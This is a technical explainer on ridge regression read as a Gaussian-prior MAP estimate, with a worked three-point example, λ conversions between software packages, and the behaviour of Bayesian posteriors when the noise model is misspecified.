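# Ridge Penalties as Gaussian Priors, and Bayesian Updating When the Likelihood Is Wrong

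## Regression, priors, likelihoods and losses

Ridge regression fits a linear equation to data while keeping its coefficients small. It minimises the sum of squared errors plus a penalty, a constant λ times the sum of the squared coefficients. The same estimate can be derived in Bayesian statistics, which describes uncertainty about unknown quantities with probability distributions and revises those distributions as data arrive. If the errors are Gaussian and the prior, the distribution assigned to the coefficients before seeing the data, is also Gaussian, the ridge estimate is the most probable value of the coefficients given the data. This derivation needs a probability model of the errors, which may be wrong. In that case, statisticians can raise the likelihood, the probability of the data as a function of the coefficients, to a power, or replace it with a loss function.

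### A line through three points

Linear regression predicts a quantity y from one or more predictors by a weighted sum:

y = β₁x₁ + β₂x₂ + … + βₚxₚ + ε

The weights β are the coefficients, and the error, or noise, ε is the part of y that the sum doesn't account for. "Linear" means linear in the coefficients, so a curve containing x² still counts, because x² can enter the sum as one more predictor (Ting, 2025, *Statistical Machine Learning for Astronomy*).

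A data set small enough to check by hand makes the definitions concrete. It has one predictor and no intercept (no constant added to the sum), so the model is y = βx + ε and the only unknown coefficient is the slope β. The predictor takes the values x = 1, 2, 3, and the matching observations are y = 1, 3, 2. For any trial slope, the sum of squared errors is

S(β) = (1 − β)² + (3 − 2β)² + (2 − 3β)² = 14 − 26β + 14β²

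The 14 in front of β² is the sum of x², and the 26 is twice the sum of xy, which is 13. The sum of y² is also 14. Least squares picks the slope that minimizes S. S is a parabola that opens upward, so its minimum is where its derivative, 28β − 26, is zero, which gives β = 13/14 ≈ 0.929.

Rewriting the parabola around its lowest point gives S(β) = 27/14 + 14(β − 13/14)². No slope can remove the error of 27/14, about 1.93. At the best slope, 13/14 or about 0.929, the second observation lies 1.14 above the fitted line and the third lies 0.79 below it. The factor 14 determines how fast the fit worsens as the slope moves away from that value.

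With several predictors, the least-squares formula becomes (XᵀX)⁻¹Xᵀy, where the matrix X has a row for each observation and a column for each predictor. The inverse exists only if no column of X is a linear combination of the others, which requires at least as many observations as coefficients. Ridge regression has no such requirement, which is one reason people use it.

### Gaussian noise and the likelihood

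So far there is no probability in any of this. Least squares returns a slope and says nothing about how far to trust it. To get further, the analyst has to assume something about the errors, and the usual assumption is that they are independent draws from a Gaussian (normal) distribution with mean zero and variance σ². The density of an observation y at a given x is then

f(y | x, β) = (1/√(2πσ²)) · exp(−(y − βx)² / (2σ²))

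The likelihood is this same expression with the data held fixed and β allowed to vary. For independent observations, one multiplies the individual densities together. Taking minus the natural logarithm turns the product into a sum, and each observation contributes

−log f(y | x, β) = (y − βx)² / (2σ²) + ½ log(2πσ²)

This is squared error divided by 2σ², plus a term that does not depend on β. For the three points, the total is S(β)/(2σ²) + (3/2) log(2πσ²). The slope with the highest likelihood is therefore the least-squares slope, 0.929, for any σ².

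The noise variance does matter for how sharply the likelihood separates one slope from another. With σ² = 1, the slope 0.929 has a likelihood about 418 times that of a slope of zero. With σ² = 4 the ratio is only about 4.5. The data and the best slope are the same in both cases, and yet the evidence against a flat line is overwhelming in one and feeble in the other. (Dividing the leftover 27/14 by 2, the number of observations less the one fitted coefficient, estimates σ² at 0.96, so σ² = 1 is a fair round value for these data.)

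The assumption of equal variances also matters because it affects the slope itself. Ting shows that when the variance differs from point to point, maximum likelihood weights each squared error by the inverse of its variance. If the third observation had variance 4 and the other two had variance 1, the best slope would rise from 0.929 to 8.5/7.25 = 1.17.

### Loss functions, log-loss and KL divergence

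A loss function assigns a number to each pairing of a parameter value with an observation, and a larger number means a worse fit. Squared error is the most familiar one. Absolute error is another, and it is the opening example in *A General Framework for Updating Belief Distributions* (Bissiri, Holmes and Walker, 2013). The median of a population minimises expected absolute error, while the mean minimises expected squared error. On the three points, total absolute error reaches its minimum of 2 at every slope from 2/3 to 1, so unlike squared error it has no unique minimiser.

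Log-loss applies to predictions that take the form of a probability distribution. It is minus the logarithm of the probability, or the density, that the prediction attached to what then happened:

log-loss = −log f(y | x)

A forecaster who gave rain a 90% chance has a log-loss of 0.105 if it rains and 2.303 if it stays dry. The loss grows without bound as the probability given to the actual outcome approaches zero. For continuous outcomes, the loss uses a probability density, which can exceed one, so the loss can be negative.

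*Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* (Waghmare and Ziegel, 2025) reviews the property that makes log-loss attractive, which is that it is a strictly proper scoring rule. Forecasters minimize their expected loss only by stating the distribution they believe. If the chance of rain is 70%, forecasting 70% gives an expected log-loss of 0.611, and forecasting 90% gives 0.765.

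The gap between those two figures, 0.154, is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence, of the forecast from the truth. In words, it is the expected extra log-loss from using one distribution, f, when another, g, is true:

KL(g, f) = ∫ g(y) log( g(y) / f(y) ) dy

The divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when the two distributions are the same. It is not quite a distance, because the order of the distributions matters. If the truth were 90% and the forecast 70%, the divergence would be 0.116. The true distribution comes first below unless stated otherwise.

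Minimising total log-loss over a family of distributions is the same as maximising the likelihood, as Waghmare and Ziegel note. Grünwald and van Ommen (2014), in *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models*, state that for the Gaussian model, expected log-loss equals expected squared error divided by 2σ², plus ½ log(2πσ²), whatever distribution produced the data. So for any fixed σ², the coefficients with the lowest expected log-loss also have the lowest expected squared error. If σ² can also vary, its best value is the expected squared error of those coefficients, and this value correctly measures the model's average squared error even when the noise is not Gaussian.

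### Prior and posterior

The likelihood is not a probability distribution over slopes. Nothing makes it add up to one, and it leaves out anything the analyst knew beforehand. Bayes' rule supplies both:

π(β | data) = π(β) · f(data | β) / ∫ π(b) f(data | b) db

Here π(β) is the prior, which expresses beliefs about β before seeing the data, and the left-hand side is the posterior, which expresses beliefs afterward. The denominator is the marginal likelihood, the probability of the data averaged over the prior. It does not depend on β, so the posterior is proportional to the prior times the likelihood, which is enough for most purposes. The marginal likelihood is needed when an analyst compares models or uses the data to set λ.

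People usually summarize a posterior distribution with a few numbers. The mode is the value with the highest density, also called the maximum a posteriori (MAP) estimate. The mean is the average over the posterior, and the variance, or its square root, the standard deviation, measures the spread. The mode and mean can differ. In an example of Ting's, earlier surveys suggest about five stars per region of sky, and an astronomer counts eight in a new region. The resulting posterior for the average count has mean 6 and variance 2, but its mode is 5.67 because the distribution is skewed. A Gaussian posterior is symmetric, so its mode and mean coincide, and ridge regression, which finds the posterior mode, therefore also finds the posterior mean.

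Gaussian updating is simple in terms of precision, the inverse of variance. Suppose an unknown quantity has a Gaussian prior with mean zero and variance τ², and is measured once with Gaussian noise of variance σ². The posterior precision is 1/τ² + 1/σ², and the posterior mean is the average of the prior mean and the measurement, each weighted by its precision. If both variances are 1 and the measurement is 1, the posterior has mean ½ and variance ½. The posterior mean approaches the measurement as τ² grows, and approaches the prior mean as σ² grows.

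With a flat prior, which favours no slope over any other, the slope's posterior given the three points is the likelihood rescaled, a Gaussian with mean 13/14 and variance σ²/14. If σ² = 1, its standard deviation is 0.267 and 95% of its probability lies between 0.40 and 1.45, a range called a 95% credible interval. A Gaussian prior centred on zero would shift the posterior towards zero, just as a ridge penalty shifts the slope estimate.

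If the noise is independent and Gaussian with variance 1, intervals built like this one would also contain the true slope in 95% of repeated samples. Statisticians call this frequency the coverage. Bayes' rule does not guarantee 95% coverage when the noise model is false.

### When the model is wrong

A model here is a family of distributions, one for each parameter value. *Bayesian inference under model misspecification* (Jewson, 2026) gives the standard definition, under which a model is correctly specified if one of these distributions generated the data and misspecified otherwise. For the three points, the family "Gaussian around βx with variance 1" is misspecified if the errors have heavier tails than a Gaussian, if their variance grows with x, if they depend on one another, or if the true relation is curved.

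By that standard almost every model in use is misspecified, as the statistician George Box meant when he said that "all models are wrong". Jewson takes no position on whether the model or the data is at fault, since an outlier may be a recording error or a valid observation of something the model left out. He does note that in models with a fixed number of parameters, the influence of a poor prior fades as observations accumulate, whereas more data generally do not fix a wrong likelihood.

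Misspecification also makes the posterior hard to interpret. A 95% credible interval is supposed to contain the true slope with probability 95%, so if no slope is true, it is unclear what the 95% refers to. Bissiri and colleagues quote Michael Goldstein, who said in 1981 that "there is no obvious meaning for Bayesian analysis in this case". They try to supply one in their paper.

When the model is wrong, no parameter value is true, so the analysis has to estimate something else, such as the KL-optimal parameter, whose distribution is closest to the truth in KL divergence. For the Gaussian model with fixed variance, this is the slope that predicts best in squared error, which is often worth knowing in its own right. Someone who cares more about the typical case than the average might prefer the slope that predicts best in absolute error. Under skewed noise, the two slopes can differ even with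 unlimited data.

The other is how strongly the data should count. Suppose a clerk enters each of the three observations twice, and the analyst treats all six rows as independent. The least-squares slope stays at 0.929, but the likelihood is squared. The posterior variance under a flat prior therefore halves to σ²/28, and the 95% interval shrinks to 0.56 to 1.30, even though the duplicates add no information. Raising the likelihood of the six rows to the power ½ exactly restores the original likelihood.

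That exponent is the inverse temperature, η. Setting η = 1 gives ordinary Bayes, values below 1 weaken the data relative to the prior, and as η approaches 0 the posterior returns to the prior. The right value is obvious in the clerk's case because we know the cause of the error, but it is much less obvious with heavy tails or uneven variances.

A generalised posterior, which replaces the likelihood with a loss function, needs the same kind of weight. A density must integrate to one, which fixes its scale, but a loss has no such constraint. Jewson observes that multiplying a loss by a constant does not change its minimiser but does change the spread of the resulting posterior. The choice of loss therefore determines the target but not how confident to be about it.

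### Four symbols

| Symbol | Name | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| λ | penalty | weight on the sum of squared coefficients, when the fit term is the plain sum of squared errors |
| σ² | noise variance | variance the model assumes for the errors |
| τ² | prior variance | variance of the Gaussian prior on each coefficient |
| η | inverse temperature | positive exponent on the likelihood, or weight on the loss |

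Papers use different symbols and names for these quantities, which can cause mistakes. Ting writes η for the prior standard deviation, which is τ in the table. Bissiri and colleagues and Jewson write w for the inverse temperature. Grünwald and van Ommen write η, as the table does, but call it the learning rate, a name that machine learning also uses for something different, the step size of an optimiser. Bissiri and colleagues also report that some authors call the weight itself a "temperature". In the table, a larger η means a lower temperature, so readers should check a paper's formula before copying a "temperature" from it.

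## Turning a ridge penalty into a Gaussian prior and back

Under a flat prior, the posterior for the slope through the three points is centred on the least-squares value, 13/14. An analyst who expects small slopes can replace the flat prior with a Gaussian one that has mean zero and variance τ². With several predictors, each coefficient gets its own independent prior of this kind. If the errors are independent and Gaussian with a known variance σ², Bayes' rule gives

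π(β | data) ∝ exp(−‖y − Xβ‖² / (2σ²)) · exp(−‖β‖² / (2τ²))

where ‖v‖² stands for the sum of the squared entries of v. The first factor comes from the likelihood and the second from the prior. Taking minus the logarithm gives

−log π(β | data) = ‖y − Xβ‖² / (2σ²) + ‖β‖² / (2τ²) + constant

Multiplying by 2σ² changes the height of this function but not the location of its minimum:

‖y − Xβ‖² + (σ²/τ²) ‖β‖² + constant

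This is the ridge objective with λ = σ²/τ², so the ridge coefficients are the MAP estimate. The penalty is larger when the data are noisier and smaller when the prior is wider.

The derivative of the objective is −2Xᵀ(y − Xβ) + 2λβ. Setting it to zero gives the estimate in closed form, with I the identity matrix:

β̂ = (XᵀX + λI)⁻¹Xᵀy

For any positive λ the inverse exists, because adding λ to the diagonal of XᵀX raises every eigenvalue to at least λ.

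The objective is quadratic in β, so it can be rewritten around its lowest point as (β − β̂)ᵀ(XᵀX + λI)(β − β̂) plus a constant. Dividing by 2σ² and exponentiating the negative gives a Gaussian density with mean β̂ and covariance matrix

σ²(XᵀX + λI)⁻¹

So β̂ is the posterior mean as well as the mode.

### Three points and a prior

Take σ² = 1 and τ² = 1/2. The prior standard deviation is 0.71, which means that before seeing the data the analyst gives 95% probability to slopes between −1.39 and 1.39. The penalty is λ = 2, and the objective is

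S(β) + 2β² = 14 − 26β + 16β² = 55/16 + 16(β − 13/16)²

The minimum is at 13/16 = 0.8125 and the posterior variance is 1/16, so the standard deviation is 0.25. The 95% credible interval runs from 0.32 to 1.30, compared with 0.40 to 1.45 under the flat prior. The data contribute 14 to the posterior precision and the prior contributes 2, so the estimate is 14/16 of the least-squares slope.

With several predictors, ridge shrinks some combinations of coefficients more than others. Suppose two predictors are strongly correlated, so that XᵀX has 10 on the diagonal and 9 off it. Its eigenvalues are 19, for the sum of the two coefficients, and 1, for their difference. With λ = 2, ridge keeps 19/21 of the least-squares estimate of the sum, about 90%, but only a third of the estimate of the difference. The data determine the sum more precisely than the difference, so the prior has more influence on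 the difference. If one predictor were an exact copy of the other, the data would carry no information about the difference, and its posterior would equal its prior.

The ridge formula is older than its Bayesian interpretation. In the 1960s the Soviet mathematician Andrey Tikhonov added a similar penalty to stabilise problems whose solutions change greatly when the data change slightly, and ridge regression is still sometimes called Tikhonov regularization, as in the documentation for the Python library scikit-learn. The statisticians Arthur Hoerl and Robert Kennard introduced ridge regression in 1970 for data with correlated predictors. They proved that some positive λ always gives a lower expected squared error in the coefficients than least squares does, although the best λ depends on the unknown coefficients. In 1972 Dennis Lindley and Adrian Smith derived the same estimator from a Gaussian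 prior, which made λ interpretable as a ratio of variances that one could estimate.

### The intercept and the units

The three-point model has no intercept. Most real models have one, and it is usually left out of the penalty. In the Bayesian reading, this corresponds to a flat prior on the intercept, with infinite variance. A flat prior does not integrate to one, but the posterior does as long as the slopes have proper priors and there is at least one observation.

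Penalising the intercept makes the estimates depend on where zero falls on the scale of y. If the three-point model gets an intercept and λ = 2 applies to both coefficients, the slope is 0.66. Adding 100 to every observation, as a change of measuring scale might do, raises the slope to 27.9, because the penalty shrinks the intercept towards zero and the slope increases to compensate. With an unpenalised intercept, the slope is 0.25 before and after the shift. A flat prior on the intercept is therefore the sensible default, though an analyst with real knowledge of the intercept can give it a prior centred at a value other than zero.

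(The drop from 0.8125 to 0.25 has nothing to do with the penalty on the intercept. Without an intercept the line has to pass through the origin, and that assumption supplies much of the evidence for a steep slope. With an unpenalised one, the slope's posterior standard deviation doubles to 0.5.)

The units of the predictors matter too. Suppose someone records x in units ten times smaller, so that the values are 10, 20 and 30. The least-squares line stays the same, but ridge with λ = 2 now gives a slope of 0.0927 per small unit, or 0.927 per original unit, so the shrinkage has almost vanished. A prior variance of 1/2 is a far weaker assumption about the effect of a small unit than about the effect of a large one. To keep the original prior, one must divide τ² by 100, which multiplies λ by 100.

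Many analysts avoid the problem by standardising, which means dividing each predictor by its standard deviation before fitting. This assumes that a change of one standard deviation has an effect of about the same size for every predictor. That is often reasonable for a mixture of ages, incomes and temperatures. It is less reasonable when the predictors already share a unit, or when one of them hardly varies in the sample for reasons unrelated to its importance. For example, a 0/1 indicator for a rare condition has a small standard deviation, so standardising weakens the penalty on its coefficient, perhaps for no good reason.

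Analysts can also state the priors directly, giving coefficient j its own variance τⱼ² and therefore its own penalty, σ²/τⱼ². The result is generalised ridge regression. *Spike and slab variable selection* uses this link for models in which each coefficient's prior variance is random. Once the variances are fixed, the posterior mean is a ridge solution in which a diagonal matrix scaled by σ² replaces λI.

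### Setting λ

If the analyst can say which effect sizes are plausible, they can use those to set τ², then calculate λ from τ² and an estimate of σ². Usually they can't, so the choice of τ² or λ has to be based partly on the data.

Cross-validation picks the λ that predicts best on data left out of the fit. The analyst splits the observations into groups, fits the model to all groups but one, measures the squared error on the remaining group, and repeats this for each group and for a range of penalties. With three observations, the only sensible version leaves out one at a time. For the running example, without an intercept, the total squared prediction error is 7.41 at λ = 0, 4.40 at λ = 2, and lowest, at 4.14, near λ = 3.3, where the fitted slope is 0.75. Most of the improvement comes from predicting the third observation, because the line fitted without it is too steep and the penalty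 flattens it.

The cross-validated error curve is often shallow around its minimum, so analysts commonly choose a larger penalty that does nearly as well. The R package glmnet reports both the λ with the lowest error and the largest λ whose error is within one standard error of that minimum. By default, it returns coefficients for the larger one. In one of the package's lasso examples, the two values are 0.076 and 0.145. Choosing the larger λ favors simpler models, so a prior variance computed from it reflects that preference as well as the data.

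The marginal likelihood offers a different criterion. Averaging over the prior makes the observations jointly Gaussian with mean zero and covariance σ²I + τ²XXᵀ, and the analyst chooses the τ² that makes the observed y most probable. For the three points with σ² = 1, the log marginal likelihood is, up to a constant,

−½ log(1 + 14τ²) + ½ · 169τ² / (1 + 14τ²)

The first term falls as the prior spreads its probability over more slopes, and the second rises as the prior allows a better fit. Their sum is highest at τ² = 0.79, where λ = 1.26 and the slope is 0.85. Maximizing over σ² as well gives σ² = 0.96 and λ = 1.22. scikit-learn's *BayesianRidge* similarly estimates both variances from the data, with very weak priors on their inverses.

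The same data give λ = 1.3 by one method and 3.3 by the other. Three points are too few to determine λ precisely, since the marginal likelihood is still 95% of its maximum at λ = 2 and 62% at λ = 0.2. With more data, the two methods tend to give similar predictions if the model is right. The marginal likelihood uses every observation without splitting the data, needs no grid of refits, and also gives an estimate of σ², so it is attractive if you trust the Gaussian model. But it relies on that model completely and can give a poor λ when the noise assumption is wrong.

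Either way, plugging the chosen λ into the posterior treats it as known, so the intervals leave out the uncertainty about λ. That uncertainty is negligible with thousands of observations but considerable with three.

### Converting λ between programs

Programs scale the terms of the ridge objective differently, so a λ copied from one to another can be wrong by a factor of thousands. It is safest to write down the objective that the program minimises and rescale it so that the fit term is the plain sum of squared errors. The coefficient of ‖β‖² is then λ.

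scikit-learn's *Ridge* needs no rescaling, because it minimises ‖y − Xw‖² + alpha‖w‖², so alpha is λ. It fits an intercept by default, so with alpha = 2 it returns 0.25 on the three points, and 0.8125 with the intercept switched off. It does not standardise the predictors. In *BayesianRidge*, alpha is the precision of the noise and lambda is the precision of the coefficients, so the ridge penalty is lambda divided by alpha. For logistic regression, scikit-learn uses a constant C that corresponds to 1/(2·alpha), where alpha is the *Ridge* parameter. Since log-loss for yes-or-no outcomes has no σ² in it, C is the prior variance τ².

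glmnet minimises the sum of squared errors divided by 2n, plus its own lambda times a penalty, where n is the number of observations. Its alpha is a mixing weight: 0 selects the ridge penalty, ‖β‖²/2, and the default of 1 selects the lasso. Multiplying the ridge objective by 2n gives

‖y − Xβ‖² + n · lambda · ‖β‖²

and so lambda should be λ/n. That holds only if y has unit variance, because glmnet rescales y to unit variance before fitting and converts the coefficients back afterwards. A blog post, *How does glmnet perform ridge regression?*, works out the correction for a model without an intercept: the equivalent λ is n · lambda / s, where s is the standard deviation of y computed with 1/n. With 100 observations, λ = 50 and s = 4, the right value of lambda is 2, while plain division by n gives 0.5.

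The simplest remedy is to standardise y beforehand, as glmnet's documentation recommends for comparisons with other software. The package also standardises the predictors by default and reports coefficients in the original units, so matching a fit on unscaled predictors requires turning off standardisation. The documentation also advises supplying a decreasing sequence of lambda values rather than a single one. If the wanted lambda is not in the sequence, the package interpolates between neighbouring fits unless the user asks for an exact fit.

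Neural-network libraries usually apply the penalty through weight decay. An optimiser such as PyTorch's *SGD* (stochastic gradient descent) moves the parameters in small steps against the gradient of the loss, and weight decay adds a constant c times the parameters to that gradient. The matching loss function, PyTorch's *torch.nn.functional.mse_loss*, averages the squared errors by default. At the minimum,

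(2/n) Xᵀ(Xβ − y) + cβ = 0

Multiplying by n/2 turns this into the ridge condition with λ = nc/2, so the decay to set is c = 2λ/n, which is 4/3 for the three points. Here n is the size of the whole training set even when each step uses a small batch, because the average gradient over a random batch estimates the average over all the data. If the loss sums the errors over all the data instead, the decay is 2λ. Weight decay also applies to every parameter given to the optimiser, including the intercept, unless the user sets its decay to zero. The conversion is for plain gradient descent, since adaptive optimisers rescale the gradient and so change the effective penalty.

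| Program | Setting | Value that corresponds to λ | Default to check |
|---|---|---|---|
| scikit-learn *Ridge* | alpha | λ | fits an intercept, does not standardise |
| scikit-learn *BayesianRidge* | lambda / alpha | λ | estimates both from the data |
| glmnet with alpha = 0 | lambda | λs/n | rescales y and the predictors |
| PyTorch SGD, mean squared error | weight_decay | 2λ/n | decays the intercept too |

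You can catch most mistakes quickly by fitting a small data set in the program and comparing the coefficients with (XᵀX + λI)⁻¹Xᵀy, computed by hand on the same centred and scaled data.

### Reading a penalty as a prior

A Gaussian prior produces a ridge penalty, but someone can use a ridge penalty without holding a Gaussian prior. The output of a ridge program is therefore not necessarily a Bayesian analysis.

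λ fixes only the ratio of σ² to τ². The pair σ² = 1, τ² = 1/2 and the pair σ² = 4, τ² = 2 both give λ = 2 and a slope of 0.8125. The 95% interval is 0.32 to 1.30 for the first pair and −0.17 to 1.79 for the second, so only the second includes a slope of zero. A penalised fit therefore gives no measure of uncertainty until someone supplies a value for σ². A partial remedy is to make the prior variance proportional to the noise variance, τ² = σ²/λ, and put a prior on σ² as well. The posterior is then centred on the ridge estimate whatever the value of σ², but its spread still has to be estimated from the residuals.

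The penalty can also be justified without a prior. With σ² = 1 and λ = 2, the expected squared error of the ridge slope is (14 + 4β²)/256 when the true slope is β, while for least squares it is 1/14. Ridge does better for every true slope between about −1.04 and 1.04, and worse outside that range. This comparison averages over repeated samples, as Hoerl and Kennard's does. The best penalty for a given true slope is σ²/β², which is the Bayesian formula with the squared slope in place of the prior variance, so in both approaches λ depends on the noise variance relative to the size of the slope.

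The posterior mode also depends on how one writes the parameter. Suppose y is a logarithm and we want the multiplicative effect θ = exp(β). The posterior for β has its mode at 0.8125, and exp(0.8125) is 2.25. But the posterior density of θ has its mode at exp(0.75) = 2.12, because exponentiating stretches the axis unevenly and so moves the peak. The same posterior therefore gives two different "most probable" values for the effect. Posterior quantiles avoid this problem, since the median of θ is exactly exp(0.8125) and interval endpoints convert the same way. Changing units is also harmless if the prior changes with them, because the mode of a Gaussian converts correctly under a linear transformation.

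The lasso replaces the squared coefficients in the ridge penalty with their absolute values. Its estimate is usually interpreted as the MAP estimate under a Laplace prior, whose density is proportional to exp(−|β|/b), and repeating the derivation gives a penalty weight of 2σ²/b. For the three points, the lasso slope is (26 − weight)/28 until the weight reaches 26, and exactly zero from there on. The posterior mode can therefore be exactly zero even though the prior gives that value zero probability. The ridge slope, 13/(14 + λ), is positive for every λ.

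The lasso's main attraction is that it can set coefficients to exactly zero, but using a Laplace prior does not amount to believing that many coefficients are zero. The Laplace distribution is continuous, so a draw from it is zero with probability zero, and the same holds for the posterior. The lasso's zeros come from taking the mode of a density with a sharp corner. At a weight of 26 with σ² = 1, the posterior mode is a slope of zero, yet the posterior mean is 0.19 and the probability that the slope is positive is 90%. Someone who believes that most coefficients are exactly zero needs a prior that puts some probability on zero itself.

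A penalty need not be minus the logarithm of a prior. Gribonval (2011), in *Should penalized least squares regression be interpreted as Maximum A Posteriori estimation?*, examined denoising, where each unknown quantity is observed once with Gaussian noise. He proved that for any prior, the posterior mean solves a penalised least-squares problem with some penalty φ. Someone who saw only the penalised problem could read its solution as a MAP estimate under a prior proportional to exp(−φ), but that would generally be the wrong prior.

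The reason lies in Tweedie's formula, which *Bayesian l₀-regularized Least Squares* (2017) also uses to pass between posterior means and penalised least squares.

 For an observation y with noise variance σ², the formula is

E[β | y] = y + σ² · (d/dy) log m(y)

where m is the marginal density of y, the prior blurred by the noise. Any prior gives some m, and hence some curve of posterior means, and a suitable penalty reproduces that curve.

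A penalty that reproduces the posterior mean can differ from minus the log of the true prior. Suppose the unknown quantity is −1 or 1 with equal probability and the noise variance is 2. The posterior mean given an observation y is then tanh(y/2). Liu (2026), in *Can one regularizer reproduce posterior means at two noise levels?*, gives the penalty that yields this estimate, a convex function on the interval from −1 to 1 with its minimum at zero. If we treat this penalty as minus a log prior, the corresponding density is smooth and highest at zero, a value the true prior rules out.

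*Reconciling "priors" & "priors" without prejudice?* (Gribonval and Machart, 2013) extended the result to linear inverse problems, which include regression. The penalty there depends on the design matrix and the noise as well as on the prior. *A flexible empirical Bayes approach to multiple linear regression* (2022) estimates coefficients by approximate posterior means, under a prior learned from the data, and rewrites the procedure as penalised least squares.

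This problem is less serious for ridge than for other penalties. The least-squares slope of the three points, b, is Gaussian around the true slope with variance σ²/14, and ridge multiplies it by 14/(14 + λ). If the result is the posterior mean for every b, Tweedie's formula implies that the derivative of log m is proportional to −b, where m is the marginal density of b. So m must be Gaussian with mean zero. Its variance is σ²/λ + σ²/14, and subtracting the noise variance σ²/14 leaves a Gaussian prior with variance σ²/λ. When the noise is Gaussian with known variance, this is the only prior that makes the ridge slope the posterior mean for all possible data. The MAP reading gives the same prior.

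With a Gaussian prior, one quadratic penalty gives the posterior mean at every noise variance, and only the weight on the fit term changes. If a better instrument cut σ² from 1 to 1/4 in the running example, λ would fall from 2 to 1/2 and the slope would rise to 0.90. The prior would stay the same. Liu proves that for any prior confined to a bounded region, no single penalty gives the posterior mean at two different noise variances, unless the prior puts all its probability on a single point. Still, the added error from reusing a penalty can be small. In the two-valued example, where the prior variance is 1, using the penalty for noise variance 2 at noise variance 3 adds only 0.0026 to the mean squared error.

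The derivation assumes Gaussian noise, but a squared-error term doesn't prove that the noise is Gaussian. *On Bayesian estimation and proximity operators* (Gribonval and Nikolova, 2018) shows that posterior means under a variant of Poisson noise, and in denoising with Laplace noise, can also solve penalised least-squares problems. Ridge also has a justification that doesn't depend on the shapes of the prior and noise distributions. If the coefficients have prior mean zero and variance τ², and the errors are uncorrelated with variance σ², then ridge with λ = σ²/τ² has the lowest expected squared error of all estimators that are linear in y. The credible intervals still depend on the Gaussian assumption, which gives a full posterior distribution with covariance matrix σ²(XᵀX + λI)⁻¹.

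## What a wrong noise model does to the posterior

Bayes' rule produces a posterior for the slope whether or not the noise is Gaussian with equal variance, and the posterior narrows with more data either way. The analyst needs to know which slope it narrows around and whether its width still measures the error in the estimate.

### Where the posterior settles

The log posterior odds between two candidate slopes equal their log prior odds plus the difference in their total log-loss. The prior term is fixed, while the difference in log-loss grows in proportion to the number of observations, at a rate equal to the difference in the slopes' KL divergences from the truth. The odds in favour of the slope with the smaller divergence therefore grow exponentially, even if neither slope is true. If x has mean square 1 and σ² = 1, a slope 0.5 away from the KL-optimal one has an expected log-loss 0.125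 higher per observation. After 100 observations, the data are expected to add 12.5 to the log-odds against it, which corresponds to a factor of about 270,000 in the odds.

*Limiting Behavior of Posterior Distributions when the Model is Incorrect* (Berk, 1966) shows that, under certain conditions, the posterior ends up confined to a set of parameter values, called the asymptotic carrier, which can contain more than one point. Suppose someone tosses a fair coin, but the model allows only 1/4 and 3/4 as the chance of heads. The two values are equally far from the truth in KL divergence. Each head multiplies the posterior odds for 3/4 by three and each tail divides them by three, so the odds depend on the number of heads minus the number of tails. That difference makes ever larger swings in both directions, so the posterior keeps moving between near-certainty in one value and near-certainty in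 the other. *Consistency a Posteriori* (Berk, 1970) gives conditions under which the posterior does converge to a single point, and shows that mild assumptions are enough for exponential models, which include the Gaussian.

Kleijn and van der Vaart (2012), in *The Bernstein-Von-Mises theorem under misspecification*, later proved that the posterior approaches a Gaussian centred on the maximum likelihood estimate, which converges to the KL-optimal parameter. They assume that this parameter is unique, that the log-likelihood is close to quadratic near it, that the prior density there is positive, and that the posterior contracts at the usual rate of 1/√n. For regression with a fixed σ², the log-likelihood is exactly quadratic in the coefficients, so these conditions are easy to meet. *Bernstein-von Mises theorem for log-concave posteriors* (2026) drops the technical smoothness assumptions for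 models whose log-likelihood and log prior are both concave, such as ridge regression with known σ².

The limit is a less reliable guide when σ² is unknown and there are many predictors. In a ridge experiment by Grünwald and van Ommen, the posterior reached the KL-optimal coefficients only at a far larger sample size than a correct model would need. The prior's influence also has to fade, and *Bernstein - von Mises theorem and misspecified models* (Bochkina, 2022) makes this an explicit condition by requiring the parameter that maximises the expected log-likelihood plus the log prior to lie close to the KL-optimal one. A fixed λ meets this condition as n grows, but a fixed glmnet lambda does not, because the equivalent λ grows with n. If x has mean square 1 and λ/n stays at 0.1, the posterior concentrates around the KL-optimal slope divided by 1.1, however large n gets.

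For Gaussian regression with fixed σ², the KL-optimal slope, which also minimizes expected squared prediction error, is the true slope if the mean of y is linear in x, even if the noise variance differs from σ² or varies with x. If the relation is curved, the best slope depends on the distribution of x. Suppose y = x² exactly and the analyst fits a line through the origin. The KL-optimal slope is 0.75 if x is uniform between 0 and 1, and 1.5 if x is uniform between 0 and 2. Two teams that study the same relation over different ranges of x will therefore converge on different slopes, even if both calculate correctly.

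The KL-optimal parameter may not be the quantity anyone wanted to estimate. *True and Pseudo-True Parameters* (2026) raises this issue for economics, where results on standard errors don't resolve it. It quotes the econometrician Halbert White, who wrote in 1982 that the estimator "may or may not be consistent for particular parameters of interest".

### Two variances for the same slope

The limiting posterior is centred correctly on the KL-optimal parameter but generally has the wrong width. To see why, write ℓ for the log-loss of one observation and define two matrices at the KL-optimal parameter:

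H = E[second derivatives of ℓ]

J = E[(gradient of ℓ)(gradient of ℓ)ᵀ]

The expectations are over the true distribution of the data. H measures how sharply the expected log-loss curves around its minimum, and J measures how much the gradient varies from one observation to the next. In large samples,

posterior covariance ≈ H⁻¹/n

sampling covariance of the estimate ≈ H⁻¹JH⁻¹/n

The expression on the second line is the sandwich covariance, with J between two copies of H⁻¹. The two covariances agree when J = H, which holds whenever the model is correctly specified. (Letters differ between papers. Bochkina writes D and V for H and J, while Kleijn and van der Vaart write V for H. The sandwich formula in the introduction to their paper is the inverse of the covariance, which appears correctly later on.)

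With a single predictor the difference is easy to derive. Let δ be the error around the KL-optimal line. The least-squares slope misses the KL-optimal slope by Σxδ/Σx². The numerator has variance n·E[x²δ²], and the denominator is close to n·E[x²], so

sampling variance ≈ E[x²δ²] / (n · E[x²]²)

posterior variance ≈ σ² / (n · E[x²])

The assumed σ² does not appear in the first formula. The posterior variance depends only on σ² and the spread of x, so it cannot reflect whether errors tend to be larger at large values of x.

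Let x be standard normal, let the error variance at each x equal x², and set σ² = 1, which is the average error variance and the value an analyst would estimate. The posterior variance of the slope is 1/n, but the true sampling variance is 3/n, because E[x²δ²] is the mean of x⁴, which is 3. The 95% credible interval extends 1.96/√n on each side of an estimate whose standard deviation is 1.73/√n, so it contains the true slope about 74% of the time. More data do not improve this coverage, because both variances shrink at the same rate.

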